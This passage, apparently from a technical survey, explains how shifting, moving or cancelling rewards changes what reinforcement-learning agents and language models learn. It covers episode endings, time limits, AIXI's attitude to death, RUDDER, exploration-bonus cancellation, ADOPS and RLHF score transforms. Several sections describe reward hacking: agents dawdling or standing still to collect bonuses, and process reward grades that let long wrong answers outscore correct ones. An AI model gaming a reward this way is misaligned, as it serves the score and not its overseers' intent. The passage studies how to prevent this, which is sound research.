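Adding c to every step of a T-step episode changes its return by

c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

or by cT if there is no discount. In discounted tasks that never end, the gain is c/(1 − γ). As before, the order is at risk only if the agent controls the length. A positive c then favours long episodes and a negative c short ones.

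Adding c to the reward on the last step changes the return by γᵀ⁻¹c. Without a discount, this change is c for every episode that ends, so the end bonus did not change the order of the delivery robot's three returns.

With a discount, even this bonus can reverse the order. Suppose the robot gets its reward of 8 or 12 on the last step of a delivery and γ is 0.9. The quick delivery takes two steps and has a return of 7.2, while the careful delivery takes four and has a return of about 8.7. An end bonus of 10 adds 9 to the quick delivery's return but only about 7.3 to the careful one's, so the totals are 16.2 and about 16.0. Any bonus above about 9.05 gives the quick delivery the higher total.

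Without discounting, a bonus that depends on the ending preserves the order among trajectories that end in the same way. Between different endings, it preserves the order only if any extra bonus for the worse trajectory is smaller than the better trajectory's lead. A bonus of 5 for any delivery gives the robot returns of 13, 17 and 0, in the right order. A bonus of 9 for being undamaged when time runs out would raise the return for circling to 9, above the quick delivery's 8. The non-zero final potentials in Grześ's example were bonuses of this kind.

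A transformation can change the order of policies even when it preserves the order of trajectories. With the lift that works 70% of the time, the delivery bonus of 5 raises the careful route's average return from 8.4 to 11.9. It raises the quick delivery's guaranteed return from 8 to 13, so the quick delivery now ranks above the careful route.

| Change | All episodes equally long | Episodes never end | Agent controls the length |
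|---|---|---|---|
| c at every step | Order survives | Order survives with a discount | Order can reverse |
| c once, at the end | Order survives | Agent never receives it | Order survives without a discount if every episode ends; otherwise it can reverse |
| Bonus that depends on the ending | Order can reverse | Agent never receives it | Order can reverse |

A designer can safely add a constant c to the reward at every step by also adding, on the last step, the discounted value of receiving c at every later step forever. With a discount factor of γ, that value is γc/(1 − γ). If c is 3 and γ is 0.9, the last step gets an extra 27 on top of its usual 3. A two-step episode then gains 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30, and so does an episode of any other length.

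Adding c to every reward before the last step and c/(1 − γ) to the last reward is potential-based shaping, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state except the final one, which has zero. Adding the constant without the last-step term is unsafe. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives the reverse calculation, in which raising every non-final potential by c lowers each reward before the last by c(1 − γ), the last reward by c, and the return of every finished episode by exactly c.

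### Rewards that leave the ending at zero

Omitting the terminal value has caused trouble in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. In GAIL, a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert, and the agent's reward depends on D. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that GAIL and similar methods implicitly give zero reward for everything after the episode ends. One common reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so each extra step adds reward and the agent has a reason to prolong the episode. Other versions are always negative, which gives the agent a reason to end it.

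Either bias can be mistaken for skill when it happens to suit the task. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for such methods, includes two small tasks that expose this. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. A method that always favours early endings does well on the −1 task and badly on the +1 task.

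*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports the effect on larger tasks. With positive rewards, agents never learned the task, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. When episodes could also end in other ways, agents with negative rewards finished sooner but succeeded less often than agents whose rewards could have either sign.

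*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* instead learns a reward for the state after the end. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) gives the resulting return for the final step as

r(s_T, a_T) + γr(s_a) + γ²r(s_a) + …

Here s_a is an extra state that the agent enters after the end and never leaves. This has the same form as the end-of-episode reward above, except that the learner estimates the reward from the expert's behaviour. However, developers have to modify the environment to add the extra state.

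Rewards learned from human comparisons of equally long clips have a related problem, because the comparisons do not determine the constant added to the reward at each step. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests letting the agent remain in its final state forever, with a reward fixed at 0, so that clips can run past the end of an episode. Adding a constant to the other rewards would then change how such a clip compares with one that stays within an episode, so the comparisons help determine the constant. The paper also suggests that the undetermined constant may partly explain why many researchers force all episodes to have the same length.

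Hand-written rewards for simulated robots often include a penalty for effort or error at each step, and the simulation stops if the robot falls over. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows for a simulated pendulum that ending the episode as early as possible can then be locally optimal, meaning that small changes to the behaviour do not improve the return. The usual remedies are a penalty for ending early and an "alive bonus" for each step the robot survives. Both change the value of ending early relative to continuing, so their size matters. If the alive bonus is too large, standing still may give a higher return than walking.

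### True endings and time limits

An episode can also stop because it reaches a time limit. If the training program resets the robot halfway along a corridor, the task is unfinished, and researchers call this truncation. They use "termination" for endings such as delivering the parcel or falling down the stairs, after which nothing more can happen in that episode. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) show in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that confusing the two changes which return the agent learns to maximise.

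The difference arises in the way many algorithms learn. They estimate the value V(s) of each state, meaning the return to expect from there, and after each step they move the estimate for the old state towards a target:

- **If the episode truly ends:** the target is r, the reward for the step, because nothing follows.
- **If it continues or the time limit merely cuts it off:** the target is r + γV(s′), where s′ is the state the agent has reached.

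Using the estimate V(s′) in the target is called bootstrapping. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 per step indefinitely and γ is 0.99, so every state is worth 100. If the program resets the robot after 200 steps and the algorithm treats the reset as a true ending, the target for the last step is 1 instead of 100. The same state gets a target near 100 when the robot visits it earlier in an episode, so the estimate settles between the two targets.

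If the time limit is part of the task, as in a timed game, running out of time is a true ending. The agent then needs to know how much time remains, because the best action can depend on it. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with two states. In the first, the agent can wait for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1. It can't leave the second state, where it receives a reward of -1 on every step. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. If the episode has more than one step, an agent that can't tell how much time remains can do no better than keep waiting.

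Another task from the same paper compares all three kinds of learner. On a small grid, reaching one goal gives a reward of 50 and reaching another gives 20. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and the episode stops after three steps. An ordinary agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not arrive in time. An agent that was given the remaining time did the same when it could arrive, and otherwise stayed put to avoid the penalty for moving. An agent that bootstrapped at the time limit learned to head for the goal with the larger reward, which is the right behaviour if the limit exists only for training.

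The same choice produced very different behaviour in Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. An agent given 300 steps and told the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This maximises the distance covered within the limit, but the robot would fall if the simulation continued. An agent trained with bootstrapping at the limit learned to hop for at least a million steps, although its training episodes lasted only 200. Without discounting, an agent given neither the remaining time nor bootstrapping sometimes learned to stay in place and collect the alive bonus.

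Ordinary agents often do reasonably well anyway. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons, including limits so long that agents rarely reach them and observations that give clues about the time. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that treating time limits as truncations significantly improved results on walking and running tasks, particularly Ant and HalfCheetah, where agents reach the limit more often. It also says that researchers often overlook this setting or leave it undocumented.

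Truncation also affects the rule for final potentials. Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever a trajectory stops, including at a time limit. This is right if the learner counts nothing after the cut-off. But a learner that bootstraps adds an estimate of the shaped value of the last state, which is V(s_T) − Φ(s_T). The terms that shaping contributes to its total are then

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) − γᵀΦ(s_T) = −Φ(s₀)

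The potential of the last state cancels without any adjustment. If the designer also sets that potential to zero at the cut-off, the first term disappears and −γᵀΦ(s_T) remains. The lava experiments therefore used a potential of zero for the goal and the lava but the ordinary potential at the time limit. Even without bootstrapping, the leftover term at the time limit would be at most about 4% of the largest potential, given γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps.

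### When ending is worth zero: the case of AIXI

In the theory of ideal agents, too, adding a constant to the reward can affect whether an agent seeks or avoids an ending. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical model of an agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected return. No computer can carry out the full calculation.

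Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1, making the distribution a semimeasure. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, meaning that it makes no more observations and takes no more actions. They prove that dying is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. This holds because an expected return weights each reward by its probability, so missing probability contributes nothing, just as a reward of 0 would.

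They then study a version of the agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that is certain to cause immediate death, as long as some other action has a non-zero value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best. This surprised them, because adding a constant to every reward normally leaves such an agent's choices unchanged. Here the constant is not added to the implicit reward of zero for death, so it acts like the bonus at every step in a task whose length the agent controls.

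If death is only a risk, the reversal can happen even when all rewards are positive. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment in which a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The agent weights successive rewards by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Subtracting 0.6 from both rewards leaves 0.4 and 1.4. Always playing safe is then worth 0.4 and always taking the risk about 0.47, so the agent prefers the risk.

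A designer can prevent this by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others. Martin and colleagues also consider deliberately giving an agent negative rewards, so that it might destroy itself once it was able to, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. They call the proposal tentative and acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, since its designers would have to give it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself.

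The results are less clear-cut for AIXI itself, which has to learn about its environment. It can never observe its own death, so each risky step it survives makes a safe environment seem more likely. Under the paper's assumptions, its estimate of the chance of death on the path it follows tends to zero, even if the true risk does not. It may still believe that actions it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would be fatal.

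Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability should be interpreted as the agent's chance of death. It may only mean that some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions, and they know of no strong argument that this tends to coincide with a real chance of death. They propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next. If designers keep the death interpretation and replace rewards with a more general measure of utility, they have to assign a utility to every history that stops. They must then choose the value of dying explicitly instead of leaving it at an implicit zero.

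## Moving and cancelling reward within an episode

When the reward arrives only at the end of an episode, designers can give the agent earlier feedback without changing the total reward. Redistribution splits the final reward and gives it in parts along the way. Cancellation adds bonuses during the episode and subtracts the same amount later.

### RUDDER: paying for changes in a prediction

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a neural network on completed episodes, whose returns are known, to predict the final return from each partial trajectory. The agent's reward for a step is the change in that prediction. For example, the agent immediately gets 2 for a step that raises the predicted return from 7 to 9, and it gets a negative reward if the prediction falls.

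Let gₜ be the prediction after step t, and count the prediction before the first step as zero. The rewards for an episode of T steps then add up to

g₁ + (g₂ − g₁) + … + (g_T − g_{T−1}) = g_T

This total is the network's last prediction, g_T, which may be wrong. RUDDER therefore adds a correction of G − g_T after the last step, where G is the true return. The total becomes g_T + (G − g_T) = G, however bad the predictions were.

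The table shows this for the delivery robot, with a network that overrates quick deliveries and underrates careful ones.

| Trajectory | Predictions after each step | Rewards for the steps | End correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: quick delivery | 6, 11 | 6, 5 | −3 | 8 |
| B: careful delivery | 6, 7, 9, 10 | 6, 1, 2, 1 | +2 | 12 |
| C: circling | 6, 4, 2, then 1 until the end | 6, −2, −2, −1, then 0 | −1 | 0 |

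Without the correction, the quick delivery would earn 11 and the careful one 10, so the network's errors would reverse their order.

The correction is a delayed reward equal in size to the network's final error. If the predictions are perfect, no correction is needed, and the expected sum of future rewards is zero after every step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call such a redistribution optimal, because the agent can then judge an action by its average immediate reward. Their example is a watch repairer deciding whether a certain brand is profitable to repair. If the repairer adds the average delivery cost to the cost of each repair, no costs remain for later, and the average over past repairs shows whether the brand is profitable.

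The arithmetic is the same as for potential-based shaping, with the prediction as the potential and the potential set to zero at the end of the episode. However, the prediction can depend on everything that has happened in the episode, while an ordinary potential depends only on the state. The scheme assumes no discounting. With γ = 0.9, moving 6 points of reward from the fourth step to the first would raise their contribution to the return from 4.4 to 6.

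In one test task, only the first two of 20 moves mattered. The right pair of moves lost 50 points immediately and earned 150 at the end, while any other pair earned 50 immediately. RUDDER learned this task much faster than potential-based shaping did, even when the potentials came from RUDDER's own redistribution. It also learned faster than the same algorithm without redistribution in 32 of 52 Atari games, and reached higher final scores in 29. The gains were largest in games with long delays, such as Bowling, where RUDDER moved reward to the actions that steered the ball. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that training the network takes extra time, that very long episodes are difficult for it, and that errors in its predictions can produce misleading rewards.

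### Methods that give up the exact match

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, learn a reward R̂(s, a) for each state and action, and train the agent on this reward alone. They choose the learned rewards to minimise the squared error

(G − Σ R̂(sₜ, aₜ))²

averaged over past episodes. There is no end correction, so the returns match only as closely as the learned rewards fit the data. If the errors are larger than the gaps between returns, the order can reverse. In exchange, the learned reward depends only on the current state and action, so standard algorithms can use it.

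Adding up the learned rewards for every step of a long episode takes a lot of computation, so Ren and colleagues pick K of the T steps at random and multiply the sum of those steps' rewards by T/K. This estimate is right on average, but it varies with the choice of steps, and this variation increases the squared error. The method therefore favours rewards that are spread evenly over the episode. For example, rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 12 have the same total as four rewards of 3. If the method samples one step and multiplies its reward by 4, the uneven rewards give an estimate of 0 or 48, while the even ones always give 12.

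One known return per episode is too little information to determine the reward of every step. The penalty helps by ruling out many erratic solutions, although the even spread it encourages hides which step mattered. Ren and colleagues found the penalty crucial in experiments on simulated robots, where the method clearly outperformed earlier ones. Sampling more steps weakens the penalty, and using all of them removes it.

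*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) uses a statistical test to find which parts of the state the agent's actions control, and gives credit only to the decisions that change those parts, rather than spreading the return over the episode. In a version of the watch-repair task, the first decision determined the return 50 steps later. Over 20 runs, the method converged after 1,532 episodes on average, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER. But this implementation of RUDDER gave only the changes in prediction as reward, without the end correction, so its returns were approximate. The task also suited the new method because the state was small and fully visible.

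The test is impractical for language-model agents, so Selvakumar replaced it with a simple rule that credits tool calls that change something. The success rate on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out with software tools, was 45.8% with this method and 35.4% without it. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Subtracting bonuses at the last step

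Redistribution doesn't help an agent that never succeeds, because all its returns are zero. Designers often give such an agent a bonus for exploration, known as intrinsic motivation. The agent might earn it by reaching places it has rarely visited or situations that a neural network predicts badly. These bonuses can distract the agent from the task. For example, researchers have shown that an agent with a bonus for unpredictable events can get stuck watching a screen of random images.

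*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to use almost any exploration bonus without changing the optimal policies. The agent receives the bonuses as usual until the last step, when it gets no bonus and loses all the earlier ones. The table applies this method to the delivery robot, using the bonus of 3 per step that originally made circling the best choice.

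| Trajectory | Bonuses before the last step | Adjustment on the last step | Return if the robot keeps a bonus for every step | Return after cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: quick delivery | 3 | −3 | 14 | 8 |
| B: careful delivery | 9 | −9 | 24 | 12 |
| C: circling | 27 | −27 | 30 | 0 |

With a discount, the subtraction must be larger than the original bonus, because it comes later and counts for less. To cancel a bonus F after k steps, the designer has to subtract F/γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, the designer must subtract 47.4 instead of 27 at the last step of circling.

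Cancellation doesn't favour any action at any point in the episode. The bonuses still to come cancel out, so the remaining adjustments sum to the negative of the bonuses already collected, scaled for the discount. The next action can't change that sum, as long as no bonus depends on later actions. Most exploration bonuses meet this condition. One exception is empowerment, which rewards states where the agent's future actions have a large influence.

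The large loss at the end can still mislead an agent early in training. If bonuses are usually positive, the agent may learn that the start of an episode is good and the end is bad, although the goal is often at the end. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a version that subtracts the average bonus from each bonus before adding the result to the reward. The added rewards are then zero on average, both during the episode and at the end.

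### Cancelling bonuses sooner

The same paper introduces generalised reward matching, which lets the designer choose when to cancel each bonus. The designer can subtract the bonus all at once or in portions, as long as the portions add up to the whole bonus, adjusted for discounting, by the end of the episode and none of them comes before the bonus. Forbes and colleagues prove that every potential-based shaping reward that meets their condition for preserving the optimal policies can be written in this form.

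A simple version cancels each bonus after a fixed delay of D steps, or at the last step if that comes sooner. With D = 0, the agent never gets any bonus. If D is at least as long as the episode, all the bonuses are cancelled at the last step. With D = 1 and no discount, the robot's constant bonus becomes +3 on the first step, 0 on the steps in between and −3 on the last.

The delay before a bonus is cancelled affects how soon the agent can learn that bonuses are worthless in the long run. If the delay is short, the agent may learn to ignore bonuses before they have guided it anywhere useful. A long delay keeps them attractive for longer, but makes it harder for the agent to connect each cancellation with the actions that earned the bonus.

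Forbes and colleagues compared delays on DoorKey-8×8, the grid task with a key and a locked door. The agent got a bonus each time it visited a square, and the bonus shrank with each repeat visit in the same episode. The agent could still earn extra reward by wasting time, for example by turning left and right on the spot. The table shows the setting with the largest bonuses. Episodes lasted at most 640 steps, and shorter ones are better.

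| When the bonus is cancelled | Original bonus | Average bonus subtracted first |
|---|---|---|
| At the last step | Did not learn the task | 51.2 steps per episode, after 1.26 million training steps |
| After 10 steps | 37.6, after 1.18 million | 38.0, after 1.19 million |
| After 1 step | 35.7, after 5.86 million | 37.5, after 1.67 million |

The agent without bonuses did not learn the task in 10 million training steps. The agent that kept its bonuses learned it after 6.07 million training steps but took 62 steps per episode, which is consistent with dawdling. With smaller bonuses and a lower discount factor, all methods learned the task and finished in 36 or 37 steps on average. The best delay depends on the task, and the theorem does not help a designer choose it.

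### Phasing bonuses out

A designer can also let the agent keep its bonuses early in training and then phase them out. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) proposed this after showing that an earlier method could change the optimal policy. That method learned a potential for states and actions from any advice a person gave, and its inventors believed that starting the potential at zero would keep the optimal policy the same. The paper also derived a correction to the method, but with it, good advice no longer made learning faster.

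Their alternative is policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent keeps separate estimates for the true reward and the advice, and combines them when it chooses an action. The weight on the advice falls from 1 to 0 during training. After that, the agent acts only on its estimate for the true reward, so the guarantee holds for any advice if the agent has enough time left to find the best policy. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) objects that a fixed schedule wastes training on bad advice and sometimes gives good advice too little time.

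### Changing only the harmful bonuses

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that cancellation is stricter than necessary. Their example is a bonus that equals the true reward on each step. It doubles every return and does no harm, but cancellation would remove all the useful information it contains. Their method, ADOPS, changes a bonus only if it would make a worse action look at least as good as the current policy, or a good action look worse.

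ADOPS uses separate estimates of the true return and the future bonuses. For each action, it calculates the bonus L that would make the action look exactly as good as following the current policy:

L = V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′)

V_E is the expected true return of the current policy, and Q_E is the expected true return if the agent takes this action first. V_I is the policy's expected total bonus from the present state, and V_I(s′) is its expected total bonus from the next state. If Q_E is lower than V_E, ADOPS reduces any bonus of L or more to just below L. If Q_E is at least as high as V_E, ADOPS raises any bonus below L to L. It leaves all other bonuses unchanged.

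For example, suppose there is no discount, and the robot's current policy has an expected true return of 8 and expected bonuses of 6. An action that leads to circling has a true return of 0, a bonus of 3 now and expected bonuses of 27 later. L is then 8 − 0 + 6 − 27 = −13, so ADOPS replaces the bonus of 3 with slightly less than −13. This lowers the action's total from 30 to just under the current policy's total of 14.

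Unlike cancellation, ADOPS allows the agent's actions to affect the total bonus. It also works in tasks that never end and with bonuses that depend on later actions. However, it preserves only the optimal policies, not the returns or the order of the other policies. The proof assumes accurate estimates and a training algorithm that does not settle on a policy when changing one action would clearly improve it. In practice, the agent must learn the estimates, which are least reliable early in training.

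### The Montezuma's Revenge experiment

Forbes and colleagues compared these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent must explore extensively before scoring any points. They used a bonus called random network distillation (RND). One neural network is trained to predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network, and the agent's bonus is the prediction error. The error is usually large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks as they become familiar.

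The table compares each method with the unmodified RND bonus. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good.

| Treatment of the bonus | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified RND | 20 | Baseline |
| Cancelled at the last step, with or without subtracting the average | 1 of each | Never scored a point |
| Cancelled after 1 step, average subtracted | 10 | Worse (p = 0.009) |
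| Cancelled after 1 step, original bonus | 10 | Worse (p = 0.031) |
| Phased out by halfway through training (PIES) | 20 | Good at first, then fell; lower at the end, but not significantly (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher on average; no significant difference reported |
| ADOPS, with its corrections phased in | 20 | Better (p = 0.038) |
| ADOPS, with corrections phased in and half the bonus | 20 | Higher on average; no significant difference reported |

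Last-step cancellation failed because of the discount. Episodes could last 4,500 steps, and the discount factor for bonuses was 0.99. To cancel a bonus from the start of such an episode, the last step has to subtract roughly 10¹⁹ times as much. The researchers observed penalties of this size, and the agents almost immediately became certain of a single action, standing still, and stopped exploring. In DoorKey, where episodes last at most 640 steps, the penalty could be at most about 620 times the bonus. The theorem holds in both games, but a learning algorithm can't cope with penalties as large as those in the longer one.

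Shorter delays avoid these enormous penalties. In single runs with different delays, shorter delays consistently did better, and a delay of one step did best. But even that did worse than leaving the bonus unchanged, so the size of the penalties can't be the only problem. The PIES agents did well while they still had bonuses, but their scores fell rapidly as the bonuses approached zero. This suggests they still needed an incentive to explore late in training. The early success of PIES may also mean that the standard bonus was too large. The ADOPS version with half the bonus supports this explanation, since it learned fastest.

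All three versions of ADOPS beat PIES, with p-values below 0.0001. The evidence that ADOPS improves on the unmodified bonus is weaker, because only one version showed a significant improvement, and that result was one of many comparisons on a single game.

### Step-by-step graders for language models

Developers train language models on mathematics and similar subjects with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. To give earlier feedback, they often add a process reward model, which grades each reasoning step. If the step grades are added to the reward for the answer, a long, plausible argument for a wrong answer can earn more than a short correct one. With 1 point for each good step, ten good steps and a wrong answer earn 10, while four good steps and a correct answer earn 5.

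Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, looked for this problem in VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 answers to 5,750 exam questions. Each answer is labeled correct or incorrect, and each reasoning step is graded 1 or −1. For each question, they checked whether the correct answers, and only those, had the highest total reward of any answer to that question.

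The researchers compared the original grades with three corrections. They adapted two of these, reward matching and ADOPS, to language models. The third, DELTA, which Gao and others proposed in 2024, limits the sum of the grades. The percentages in the table are out of all answers.

| Reward | Wrong, highest total | Correct, lower total | Correct, highest total | Wrong, lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
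| Original | 3.2 | 44.8 | 7.4 | 44.6 |
| DELTA | 13.5 | 0.6 | 51.6 | 34.2 |
| Reward matching and ADOPS (same results) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.2 | 47.8 |

The first two columns of figures count errors that are not equally serious. A correct answer may have a lower total only because another correct answer has more good steps. Training would then favour longer answers, but not necessarily wrong ones. It is more serious when a wrong answer has the highest total. The original reward produced about 2,700 such errors, and DELTA produced more than four times as many, although it nearly eliminated the other kind.

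The adapted reward matching subtracts the average grade of an answer from each of its grades. For example, grades of 1, 1, 1 and −1 have an average of 0.5, so they become 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, which add up to zero. The adjusted grades of any answer add up to zero, because subtracting the average from each of n grades removes n times the average, which is their sum. The grades therefore don't affect the total, which is 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one, however long the answer is. There is no discount, so the adjustments can't grow as they did in Montezuma's Revenge. The average is known only once the answer is complete, but developers usually collect whole answers before they update the model.

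The adjusted grades can still affect training if the algorithm credits each step only with the rewards from that step onwards. They have no effect if it credits every step with the answer's total reward. Many algorithms leave out earlier rewards because an action normally can't change them, but here it can, because each grade changes the average.

Suppose an answer has three good steps, and its last step is either badly graded but gives the correct answer, or well graded but gives a wrong one. The badly graded step receives −1.5 for its grade and 1 for the correct answer, which total −0.5. The well-graded step receives 0. An algorithm that ignores the earlier rewards would therefore favour the wrong answer, even though the rewards over the whole answer still total 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one.

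Once the adjusted grades sum to zero, reward matching can't produce errors in the table, whatever the data. The table therefore shows that the original grades can reward wrong answers and that the correction removes this incentive from the totals. It does not show that the correction produces a better model, because the study did not train a language model with these rewards.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, trained models with step-by-step feedback from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Every step of a correct proof earned full marks. In a failed proof, the steps before the first error received one score, and all steps from the error onwards received another. Lean rejects invalid steps even when they look plausible, but a valid step that contributes nothing to the proof still counts as sound.

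For one model with 7 billion parameters, training raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts from 56.7% to 59.2% on the MiniF2F benchmark. On ProofNet, the share stayed at about 19%. Kim and Yun also found that step-by-step feedback beat training on the final result alone in most of their tests. Their method does not cancel the step scores, and they describe it only as an approximation to potential-based shaping, with the chance of completing the proof as the potential. They also tried crediting each step with the sum of later rewards, but this made training unstable.

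## Calibrating a single score for a whole response

A program can't check whether a summary is clear or advice is helpful the way it can check a proof, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for such tasks. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate neural network, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the scores predict those choices. Most reward models assume the Bradley–Terry model, the earlier formula for noisy human choices. With β = 1, the probability that people prefer a response with score r₂ to one with score r₁ is σ(r₂ − r₁), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

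The reward model scores only complete responses. The reward is zero for every token before the last, and the whole score for the last token. Without a discount, the return equals the score, so any change to the score is a terminal adjustment. A designer can therefore apply any function to the score without working out how to spread the change over the tokens.

This also applies to corrections that look like potential-based shaping. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds the output of a second network to the score and constrains it to be roughly a sum of changes in potential from token to token. Chu argues that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But the final potential isn't zero, the problem Grześ identified, so the added term can favour one finished response over another, and the optimal policy isn't guaranteed to stay the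 same. The term may still be useful. In Chu's experiments, it raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, from 84.3% to 90.8%.

### Picking the best of several responses

The simplest use of a score needs no further training. The language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A strictly increasing rescaling never changes which response that is. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, give the probability of ending up with response y, assuming that no two responses tie:

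N · π(y) · C(y)ᴺ⁻¹

Here π(y) is the probability that the model writes y in one attempt, and C(y) is the probability that another attempt scores lower than y. The scores affect the formula only through C(y), which depends on their order.

Suppose a model is equally likely to write any of three responses, with scores of 0, 1 and 2. The best of four attempts is the top response unless all four miss it, so the probability of getting the top response is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%. Squaring the scores to 0, 1 and 4 doesn't change which response is selected.

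### Training with a penalty

Training usually includes a penalty for departing from the starting model, which helps to keep the language fluent. The model maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · E[log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x))]

where x is the prompt, π₀ is the starting model and β is now the weight of the penalty. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart.

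At the optimum, the model can't gain by moving a little probability from one response to another. This requires r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) to have the same value for every response to a given prompt. Solving for π gives the penalised optimum:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies the formula to the three equally likely responses, with β = 1.

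| Change | Scores | Lowest response | Middle response | Highest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 5 added | 5, 6, 7 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| Doubled | 0, 2, 4 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| Squared | 0, 1, 4 | 1.7% | 4.7% | 93.6% |

Squaring the scores keeps their order but moves most of the remaining probability to the top response. Even doubling them changes the optimum, with the same effect as halving β, because the penalty doesn't double too. By the expected-utility theorem, a positive affine transformation preserves the ranking of all gambles over returns, but here the only affine change that preserves the optimum is adding a constant. The constant can differ between prompts because Z(x) cancels it out.

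Without a penalty, a fully trained model would always write the highest-scoring response under any of the four sets of scores. With a penalty, the rescaling matters because the size of the gap between two scores determines how much extra penalty the better response is worth.

### The centred log-sigmoid

Human comparisons fix the gaps between scores only through the Bradley–Terry formula, and nothing guarantees that these gaps measure how much better one response is. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, therefore derive a rescaling from an explicit goal. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The trained model should then write what the starting model would write, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying the starting model's probabilities by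 the probability that each response is good. With β = 1, the penalised optimum does this if the reward is the logarithm of that probability:

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

For other values of β, the optimum uses the probability raised to the power 1/β.

Far below the reference, u rises almost one-for-one with r, but above the reference it levels off towards zero. Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by about 10, although few readers would notice the difference between the two responses. Training on the transformed scores multiplies those odds by only 1.01. In the three-response example, with the middle response as the reference, the probabilities become 18%, 33% and 49%.

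Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on conversations that people had judged for helpfulness or harmlessness. For helpfulness, the reference score was the estimated 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's responses to the prompt. For harmlessness, it was the score of a refusal such as "I can't answer that". Among models that had moved equally far from the starting model, those trained on transformed scores won more often, as judged by both a larger reward model and another language model. They also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional, two features that the reward model scored too highly.

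Neither part of the transformation helped on its own. Subtracting the reference score made no difference, as the formula for the optimum predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid without the subtraction made the results worse. Comparisons are only between responses to the same prompt, so a score of zero may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. Because the log-sigmoid bends at zero, it flattens the scores too early on some prompts and not at all on others.

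### Combining several goals

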